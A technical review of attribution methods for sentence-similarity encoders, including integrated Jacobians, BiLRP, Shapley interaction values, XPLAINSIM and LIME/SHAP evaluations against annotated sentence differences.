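Joint Search LIME comes from image search. It fits xᵀWy with no restriction on W, and each coefficient in W belongs to a pair of words, one from each text.

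Unlike a removal test, generalized infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions and compares the prediction with the distance between two real sentences, so it avoids texts broken by removing words. But it is a stricter test than LIME is designed to meet, because a local explanation can be right about its own pair and wrong about another, especially if the two pairs share few words.

Even the lowest error in the table is large. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues chose the pairs for their user study to match the distribution of distances in the dataset, with 40% below 0.25, 40% from 0.25 to 0.75, and 20% above 0.75. If the distances are spread evenly within those ranges, always guessing 0.375 gives an average error of about 0.26. The full matrix barely beats that guess, and LIME does much worse. The correlations are better evidence for the quadratic form, because they show that its predictions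 carry some information about the neighbouring pair, while LIME's carry almost none.

The near-perfect fits on the explained pairs mean little, because each explanation used only ten masked pairs and a full matrix has enough free entries to fit ten scores almost exactly. LIME presumably had the same ten, far below its default of 5,000, so the test may understate how well LIME performs. The test didn't include SHAP.

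### Integrated Jacobians

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends Integrated Gradients from one input to two. The result is a table with a row for each token of text a and a column for each token of text b.

The method starts by choosing a reference for each text, r_a and r_b, which is a string of padding tokens of the same length. It then explains the quantity

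f(a, b) − f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b),

where f is the similarity score. If a reference scores zero with every text, the last three terms vanish and only the score remains. Ordinary encoders don't have such a reference, so Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's vector from every embedding, which places the reference at the zero vector.

Next, the method moves from each reference to the real text in N equal steps. At every step it computes the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each number in the input. The average over the steps is the integrated Jacobian, J_a for one text and J_b for the other. The two can be computed separately because the encoder never sees both texts at once. The value for input number i of text a and input number j of text b is

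Pᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_aᵀ J_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ.

Each token has hundreds of input numbers, so the last step adds up all the values for each pair of tokens. In the miniature, the encoder only adds word vectors, so the Jacobian is the same at every step and the result is the table of six products.

In one of the paper's examples, where the similarity is 0.82, the table links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". The table's entries sum to within about 0.001 of the score with 500 steps.

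That error depends heavily on which layer's vectors count as the input. For a 12-layer encoder built on MPNet, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005 at layer 9, while layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002. The errors for earlier layers had not started to converge after 2,500 steps. With a RoBERTa-based encoder, the error after 2,500 steps was only 0.01 even for the input itself. In practice, users attribute the score to a late layer's vectors.

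By layer 9, however, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information about "not". Opitz and colleagues' objection to matching last-layer vectors therefore applies here too, though less strongly.

Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct because they add up to the score. As with SHAP, a correct total doesn't guarantee that each attribution is useful. The largest attributions alone can also add up to a total far from the score. Across 1,000 test pairs, the largest 5 percent added up to 77 percent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 percent took at least 78 percent of the attributions.

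The method also takes a lot of computation. With standard automatic differentiation, a Jacobian takes one backward pass for each number in the embedding. Fifty steps for two texts with 768-number embeddings take 76,800 backward passes, although at layer 9 each pass runs through only the last few layers.

### Encoders without retraining

Shifting the embeddings changes the model, so the 2023 method requires fine-tuning, and the user explains a different encoder from the one in use. The method also replaced the cosine with a dot product. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), Möller, Nikolaev and Padó restore the cosine, arguing that the steps come close to the reference but never reach the zero vector, where the cosine is undefined. The resulting model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.875 with human ratings, not significantly different from the 0.878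 of an unshifted model with the same training.

They also offer an approximation that skips the shift, for use with unmodified encoders. Without the shift, the three reference terms no longer vanish. Two strings of padding are very similar to each other, so the entries add up to roughly the score plus 1. For a pair of sentences about a dog chasing a kitten, the score was 0.703 and the reference terms were 0.030, 0.051 and 0.987. The entries must then add up to 0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609, more than twice the score, and the table doesn't show which entries contain the surplus.

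Möller and colleagues compared the approximate tables with exact ones from the shifted model. At layer 11, the rank correlation was 0.81 for pairs with a similarity above 0.75. For pairs above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. The strongest entries agreed more closely, with a Jaccard index for the top three of 0.88 at layer 11 and 0.75 at layer 8. The two versions didn't agree for very dissimilar pairs. The approximation is most reliable close to the output, where the vectors correspond least to individual words. Some of the disagreement may also come from comparing two separately trained models.

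In both versions, a negative entry doesn't prove that two words clash. The positive entries sometimes add up to more than the highest possible score, and negative entries must then bring the total down. Möller and colleagues suspect that some of these negative entries are assigned to neutral token pairs.

### BiLRP

BiLRP also produces a table of token pairs, but it needs no reference text and no path of small steps. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes one output number back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it. BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings, so two 768-number embeddings take 1,536 backward passes. If token i of one text receives rₘ(i) from the m-th number in its embedding, and token j of the other text receives r′ₘ(j) from the m-th number in its own, the value for the pair is the sum of rₘ(i) r′ₘ(j)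 over all m.

BiLRP needs special rules for transformers, such as treating the attention weights as constants. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, tested it with these rules on a task where the correct explanation is known. They trained a BERT-based model to output the number of nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should get credit. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the correct table of word-pair scores was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for multiplying token vectors, and 0.62 for a method that uses plain second derivatives.

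They didn't test LIME or SHAP, but their model would suit both. If one sentence is held fixed, the correct value for each noun in the other sentence is the number of matches that noun is in.

Like other gradient methods, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP need access to the encoder's internals, which LIME and SHAP do not.

### Word pairs from masking alone

Masking can produce word pairs too. Take word i of text A, word j of text B, and any set T of the other words in both texts. Their joint effect is

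Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This has the same four terms as the starting point for integrated Jacobians, but with two words in place of two whole texts. A positive value means the words add more together than separately.

The effect usually depends on T, so we have to average it over the possible choices of T. If the two texts have M words in total, the Shapley interaction index gives each T a weight of |T|! (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)!, while the Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the Shapley version to the cosine between an image and a caption, but with an extra factor of one half, so its values are half those of the standard index.

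For the raw dot product, Δᵢⱼ(T) is the same for every T, and both indices return the table of six products. For the cosine, the Shapley interaction index gives these values, counting the score as 0 whenever either text is empty:

| | Word 1 of B | Word 2 of B | Word 3 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of A | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Second word of A | 0.42 | −0.47 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.62 | −0.14 | 0.34 |

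Word 2 still matches one word of A and clashes with the other, but the clash is now larger. The column totals are close to the SHAP values with A fixed (0.569, −0.155 and 0.293), so single-word scores seem to summarize the pairs reasonably well, at least in this example.

The six values add up to 0.82, not the score of 0.707. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that the Shapley interaction index doesn't divide up the score, because the single-word Shapley values already account for all of it. Their alternative adds a coefficient for every pair of words to KernelSHAP's regression, and the single-word and pair coefficients together add up to v(N) − v(∅). Faith-Banzhaf, an equally weighted version, doesn't have this property.

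### The cost of scoring pairs

Two ten-word sentences have 20 words and 190 word pairs, counting pairs within a sentence. A regression with a coefficient for each word and pair, plus a constant, has 211 coefficients, so fitting it requires at least 211 masked scores. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of words. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, an image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs. They limit the number by scoring only pairs among the 72 most important tokens, or only pairs that link the image to the caption.

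Masking the two inputs separately also saves encoder calls. If m masked images and m masked captions each go through the encoder once, comparing every image with every caption gives m² scores. On the hardware tested, this made the model's computation more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. However, the m² scores share the same masks, so in the worst case they are only about as useful as m independent scores. The method relies on keeping each token independently with a fixed probability, as Banzhaf sampling does. It is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split between the two inputs in the same way.

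For short sentence pairs, the same idea lets us compute any of these interaction indices exactly, without sampling. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 masked versions, so encoding all 2,048 versions of two such sentences is enough to score all 1,048,576 combinations. At the speed assumed earlier for a BERT-sized encoder, the encoding takes about 1.2 seconds, which is less than encoding LIME's default 5,000 texts would take. Computing all the similarity scores from the embeddings takes fewer operations than encoding one of the sentences.

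A rougher table takes even less computation. A user who has explained B with A fixed can delete one word of A, repeat the calculation with the same masked versions of B, and subtract the new values from the old. Doing this for every word of a ten-word A takes only ten extra encodings, because the vectors for B can be reused. If the score is a raw dot product and the words don't affect each other's vectors, the differences are exactly the word-pair products.

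The phrase-replacement method that Lozano and colleagues timed also links phrases across two texts, because it records how much each swap raises the similarity score. If a swap raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0, those two phrases account for the 0.4 difference. The method works with any encoder, but it finds only mismatches and can't show which words already match.

### Comparisons on image-text encoders

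The most direct comparisons between single values and pair values come from encoders for images and captions. In Baniecki and colleagues' test with four combined pictures, pair values from masking did better than Shapley values. The integrated-Jacobian method, which Moeller and colleagues had adapted to images, scored 0.73 with one object, 0.88 with two and 0.92 with four. It beat the masking method whenever there was more than one object.

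The masking method did better than the gradient method in the removal test. Baniecki and colleagues think the gradient method ranked tokens poorly because it scores only links between image and caption, leaving out effects within the image or within the caption. A table can therefore correctly show which parts of the image and caption match, yet be a poor guide to how the score changes when tokens are removed.

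Moeller and colleagues compared their method with InteractionLIME, which fits a product of caption words and image regions to the scores of masked inputs, much like Joint Search LIME. They reimplemented InteractionLIME because its code was not available. For each object named in a caption, they checked whether the image patch with the highest value lay inside the object's bounding box. On COCO photographs with OpenAI's CLIP model, the patch was inside the box for 79.0 percent of objects with their method and 34.9 percent with InteractionLIME.

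The result for captions was very different. The table shows the area under the similarity curve as each method's top-ranked parts are removed, so lower is better.

| Parts removed, model | Integrated Jacobians | InteractionLIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, OpenAI | 16.33 | 20.25 | 20.47 |
| Caption tokens, OpenAI | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Image patches, fine-tuned LAION | 65.94 | 83.43 | 85.04 |
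| Caption tokens, fine-tuned LAION | 4.32 | 4.05 | 7.52 |

InteractionLIME was barely better than chance on images, but on captions it matched the gradient method with one model and beat it with the other. Captions are closer than images to the sentence pairs scored with a text encoder, so the poor image results are not strong evidence against LIME-style pair explanations for text.

### The XPLAINSIM toolkit

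*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) describes XPLAINSIM, a Python package that provides the approximate version of integrated Jacobians for most current embedding models. Its raw tables tend to contain many similar values, so the package can reduce them to a short list of links. The MaxAlign setting keeps a link only if each token is the other's strongest match. FlowAlign finds the best overall matching between all the tokens of the two sentences, favouring pairs with higher attributions.

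Opitz and colleagues compared these links with reference word alignments between English and ten other languages. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.638 for the best encoder with FlowAlign and 0.591 with MaxAlign. Matching words by position scored 0.253. This comparison tests plausibility, because the reference alignments show which words translate each other, not which links the encoder uses. FlowAlign may also supply some of the structure itself, since it raised the score of XLM-R, a language model not trained for sentence similarity, from 0.114 to 0.494.

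A second study looked at a search model's attributions for passages in MS MARCO. It found that 97.6 percent of the values for common function words such as "the" were within 0.05 of zero, while those for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. The study added up each passage word's links to the whole query, so LIME or SHAP could test this finding with the query fixed.

Neither of the package's two other modules explains an existing encoder. One trains a new embedding with separate blocks of numbers for aspects such as named entities. The other compares graphs of the sentences' meaning and computes its own similarity score. It scores "Barack Obama holds a talk" and "Hillary Clinton holds a talk" at 80 out of 100 overall and 60 for named entities.

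Opitz and colleagues warn that the token-pair method takes too much computation for long texts without further changes. They plan to add Shapley values but don't compare their tables with LIME or SHAP. This comparison would be simple to run on short sentences. Summing each column of the table gives one value per word of B. A removal test can then compare these values with LIME's and SHAP's for the same encoder and fixed text.

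## Do the attributions match the differences people see?

Someone who reads two similar sentences side by side can usually point to the words that make the meanings differ. One way to test LIME and SHAP is to check whether the words they mark as lowering the similarity score are the same ones. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness. If a "not" has no effect on the encoder's score, a faithful explanation leaves the word unmarked, but the test counts that as a mistake.

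An obvious difference between two sentences can have little effect on their similarity score. The project page *Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) gives an example in which an athlete wins a silver medal at the 2024 Olympics in one sentence and first place in the other. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.91, so making the sentences identical would raise the score by only 0.09.

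### A dataset of marked differences

Lozano and colleagues built their 1,000 sentence pairs from existing datasets on fact-checking, paraphrases and negation. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote one or more phrases in each sentence, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes changing it. For example, "It was restored in the 1980s" became "It was destroyed in the eighties", where "destroyed" changes the meaning and "the eighties" changes only the wording. The model often labelled its changes wrongly, so the researchers assigned the labels themselves and checked every rewritten phrase.

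The dataset has 1,296 pairs of phrases, and exactly half of them differ in meaning. In 429 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, none of the changes affects the meaning. A method therefore has to identify differences in meaning and ignore mere rewording.

Six people new to the task annotated 100 of the pairs. Lozano and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The annotators' average agreement with each other was 0.87 on whether a phrase had changed its meaning, 0.74 on where the phrase began and ended, and 0.66 on how many phrases had changed. Their agreement with the dataset on the same three questions was 0.91, 0.67 and 0.61. Some of the disagreement about the number of changed phrases probably came from expressions joined by "and", which can count as one phrase or two. So people largely agree on what the differences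 are, but even a careful annotator would not reproduce every phrase boundary.

### Turning attributions into spans and scoring them

LIME and SHAP give each word a number, while the dataset contains marked phrases, or spans. To compare them, Lozano and colleagues mark every word whose dissimilarity value is above a threshold and join neighbouring marked words into spans. They then match these to the dataset's spans so that the start and end positions line up as closely as possible.

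For each matched span, precision is the share of the marked words that are in the reference span, and recall is the share of the reference words that the method marked. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the sentence about the enterprise version of a program, SHAP marked "Enterprise" and "to". The reference spans are "Enterprise version" and "between 1GiB to 128GiB". Both marks have a precision of 1, with recalls of 1/2 and 1/4, so their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.40, and the average is 0.53. The second mark counts as a partial match even though "to" appears in both sentences and has nothing to do with the difference.

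The formula also rewards marking too many words. If one four-word phrase differs in an 11-word sentence, which is about average for this dataset, marking the whole sentence gives a precision of 4/11, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.53.

A method cannot benefit from this on pairs with no difference in meaning. On these pairs, each method's precision, recall and F1 are equal, which suggests that a sentence scores 1 if the method marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one word.

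### LIME's lead comes from pairs with no difference

The table gives F1 scores for both methods with two encoders, along with some alternatives. Lozano and colleagues don't clearly report the score for SHAP with all-mpnet-base-v2 on pairs with a difference, but it can be calculated from the other two scores in its row.

| Method | All pairs | No difference in meaning | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
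| LIME, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.463 | 0.782 | 0.223 |
| LIME, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.294 | 0.371 | 0.236 |
| SHAP, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.366 | 0.434 | 0.313 |
| SHAP, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.266 | 0.356 | about 0.20 |
| Phrase replacement, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.469 | 0.529 | 0.423 |
| Marking nothing | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Marking every word absent from the other sentence | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.690 | 0.838 | 0.574 |
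| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.750 | 0.895 | 0.640 |

At their best settings, LIME scores 0.463 and SHAP 0.366, while marking nothing scores 0.429. LIME beats marking nothing by only 0.034 because it gains 0.127 by finding some of the real differences but loses 0.093 by marking harmless rewording.

SHAP's best setup outscores LIME's, 0.313 to 0.223, on pairs that contain a difference. The SHAP figure comes from the paper's appendix; the main table prints 0.131, which appears to be a misprint. These pairs make up 57 percent of the dataset, so a score of 0.131 on them would give an overall score of about 0.26, while 0.313 gives about 0.365, very close to the reported 0.366.

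These best setups differ in both encoder and threshold, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method. SHAP has the higher overall score with the smaller encoder, and LIME does with the larger one.

Neither method is good at finding the differences. A string comparison that uses no model and marks every word missing from the other sentence scores 0.542 on pairs with a difference. It fails on harmless rewording, where an encoder ought to help because it should give synonyms similar vectors.

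RoBERTa and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do much better on both kinds of pair. Their results show that a model can find most of the annotated differences, so unclear annotations can't account for the low scores of LIME and SHAP. But neither RoBERTa nor Claude explains the encoder's similarity score.

### A second dataset without unchanged pairs

Lozano and colleagues also tested the methods on data from SemEval-2016, where annotators had already aligned phrases across sentences and labelled how they were related. They kept only the 109 of 2,929 pairs that had phrases labelled as opposites. Every pair therefore contains a difference, so a method that marks nothing scores zero.

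| Method and encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.247 | 0.529 | 0.306 |
| SHAP, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.243 | 0.480 | 0.293 |
| LIME, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.253 | 0.395 | 0.269 |
| LIME, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.109 |
| Phrase replacement, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.249 | 0.842 | 0.362 |

At their best settings, SHAP scores 0.306 and LIME scores 0.269. The paper's main table shows a much wider gap, 0.306 to 0.109, because it reports LIME with the larger encoder, which worked better for LIME on the other dataset.

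The smaller gap may have little to do with how the two methods rank words. With the smaller encoder, LIME, SHAP and phrase replacement all have a precision of about 0.25, and their F1 scores rise with their recall. A lower threshold for LIME might therefore have closed the gap. The gap is also less than twice its standard error, if the two scores' errors are independent.

All these scores are probably too low, because the SemEval labels leave out many real differences. For example, annotators labelled "a woman" and "a man" as similar, so a method that marks them as different loses precision.

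### An insensitive encoder, a poor explainer or a bad threshold

Lozano and colleagues warn that attributions from LIME or SHAP can only be as good as the encoder's sensitivity to differences in meaning, and they see the low scores as a sign that embedding models lack it. Independent evidence supports this, at least for negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

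Results for a whole dataset were less extreme. Among the pairs that people had rated most similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77 percent of cases, averaged over the encoders. Among pairs with the next-highest ratings, it did so in only about 48 percent. Cao's encoders include all-mpnet-base-v2, which Lozano and colleagues also used.

Insensitivity to negation also varies between encoders. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026, *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*) insert either "not" or a harmless article into a sentence and measure how similar the result is to the original. If an encoder represents meaning well, "not" should lower the similarity more than the article does. A Dutch model separated the effects of the two insertions almost completely on short descriptions of skills, with an overlap of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An MPNet encoder separated them poorly, and Keuren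 and colleagues conclude that it reacted mainly to the shift in word positions. However, they insert the word at a random position, so many of the altered sentences are ungrammatical.

Encoders respond more reliably to other kinds of change. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) took Wikipedia edits that reversed whether a claim was supported, and paraphrased the sentences from before and after each edit. Most of the edits changed a number or a name, and only about 1 percent added or removed a negation. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting version above the agreeing one for only 1.2 percent of the paraphrases. The encoder therefore registered nearly every edit, though perhaps only slightly. A small difference is enough to rank two sentences correctly, but it may be too small to push a word's attribution over a fixed threshold.

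The encoder can't be the only reason LIME scores low, because the phrase-replacement method uses the same encoder as LIME's best setup and scores 0.423 on pairs with a difference, compared with LIME's 0.223. The phrase-replacement method also helped the encoders recognize paraphrases. Lozano and colleagues first called two sentences paraphrases if their similarity was above a threshold, then also required the method to find no differing spans. Accuracy on a set of deliberately confusing pairs rose from 0.720 to 0.808 with the smaller encoder and from 0.795 to 0.868 with the larger one.

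Phrase replacement suits this dataset, since each second sentence came from replacing phrases in the first. It measures the effect of changing a word, whereas LIME and SHAP measure the effect of removing it. The earlier sentences about a man playing a harp and a man playing a keyboard have a similarity of 0.62. Replacing "keyboard" with "harp" raises the score to 1. Deleting "keyboard" leaves a sentence with no instrument, and the score might fall to, say, 0.55. LIME and SHAP could then correctly give "keyboard" a positive attribution, although any reader would mark it as the difference between the sentences. That attribution would be faithful to the effect of removing the word, but the reader wants to know the effect of changing it.

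Choosing the threshold is a further problem. With all-mpnet-base-v2, LIME used a threshold of 0.001 and marked nothing in about 78 percent of the cases with no difference in meaning. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, it marked nothing in only 37 percent, even though the threshold was 30 times higher, so the same threshold can be strict for one encoder and lenient for another. Lozano and colleagues split their data into five parts to train RoBERTa on four and test it on the fifth, but left the other four unused when testing LIME and SHAP. If they chose the thresholds by looking at the test results, the best scores are somewhat too high.

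An experiment on the same 1,000 pairs could separate the three causes. The first step, which needs neither LIME nor SHAP, would be to reverse one difference at a time and record how much the similarity rises. In "It was destroyed in the eighties", for example, this means changing "destroyed" back to "restored", then separately changing "eighties" back to "1980s". Testing all 1,296 phrase pairs this way would take about one extra encoding each. If changes of meaning affect the score no more than harmless changes of similar length, the encoder is insensitive to the difference, and no faithful explanation could reliably tell them apart.

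The next step is to calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for only those pairs where the encoder does respond to the change of meaning. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen word from the differing phrase has a higher dissimilarity value than a randomly chosen word from outside it. Chance level is 0.5, and the measure requires no threshold. A high AUC with a low F1 would suggest that the threshold is the problem. The researchers could then set it separately for each method and encoder, using the four unused parts of the data.

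A low AUC on these pairs would suggest a problem with the explainer. Exact Shapley values for an 11-word sentence need only 2,048 masks, so it would be easy to check whether sampling error or PartitionSHAP's grouping is responsible. If the exact values also have a low AUC, the reason is probably that removing a word doesn't reliably show what changing it would do.

### An earlier test on translation errors

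One competition used measures of this kind that need no threshold. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) asked teams to predict the quality of a machine translation and identify the words responsible for a low score. Annotators had rated each translation and highlighted its errors, and the organisers treated the task as a test of plausibility.

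The organisers supplied three baselines. One gave words random scores, and another applied LIME to TransQuest, a model trained to predict translation quality. The third applied SHAP to XMoverScore, which compares the word embeddings of the source and the translation and needs no quality ratings for training. Neither compares sentences using a single vector for each, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentence embeddings. The table gives the AUC for words in the translation. It also includes results from a team from Unbabel and the University of Lisbon that used attention weights and, like the baselines, had no word-level training data.

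| Languages | LIME on TransQuest | SHAP on XMoverScore | Attention weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Romanian–English | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Russian–German | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| German–Chinese | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

LIME and SHAP did somewhat better than chance on the first two language pairs and little better or worse on the others, for which the teams had no quality ratings to train on. The table can't show which method is better, because each explains a different model.

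It does suggest that the choice of explainer matters. For Romanian, the model behind the attention weights and the one behind LIME predicted overall quality equally well, both correlating at 0.90 with human ratings, but the attention weights identified errors far more accurately. LIME and SHAP may have been at a disadvantage because, as with sentence pairs, deleting a wrong word doesn't supply the right one. Fomicheva and colleagues suggested that a future competition could cover semantic textual similarity.

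### Predicting the score from an explanation

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict the encoder's output, rather than comparing the explanations with annotations. They asked 41 people, most with a background in data science, engineering or business analytics, to predict whether the encoder would rate sentence pairs as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. The survey covered ten pairs, five short and five long, each shown with three different explanations.

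Two of the five kinds of explanation listed important words, one from the full matrix of word pairs and the other from the simpler diagonal version, which has no reduction for substituted words. The other three showed comparable sentence pairs with the encoder's output for each. For example, the best comparison for the harp and keyboard sentences was a man playing hackysack and a man playing a keyboard. Their distance was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the original pair.

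People predicted the category significantly more accurately with the full matrix than with the diagonal version (p = 0.00003). The diagonal version did worst on short sentences but came closer on long ones. The researchers' own method for choosing comparable pairs was more than 80 percent accurate, slightly better than the full matrix, but that difference was not significant.

The result for the matrix is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants who saw important words also saw the distance that the explanation predicted. One commented that "it tells you directly the option you should choose", and another reported simply following it. The full matrix reproduces the encoder's distance almost exactly on the pair it explains, while the diagonal version is off by 0.077 on average, so participants could have done better with the full matrix without looking at the words. The comparable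 pairs indicated the answer less directly, and following the majority of them would have produced an accuracy of only 40 percent.

No participants in the study saw only the two sentences, so it can't show how much any explanation improved on people's own judgement. It also didn't test LIME or SHAP. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues left LIME out because it gives two coefficients to each word the sentences share. Holding one sentence fixed avoids that problem, so a similar study could include both methods, as long as participants don't see the predicted score.
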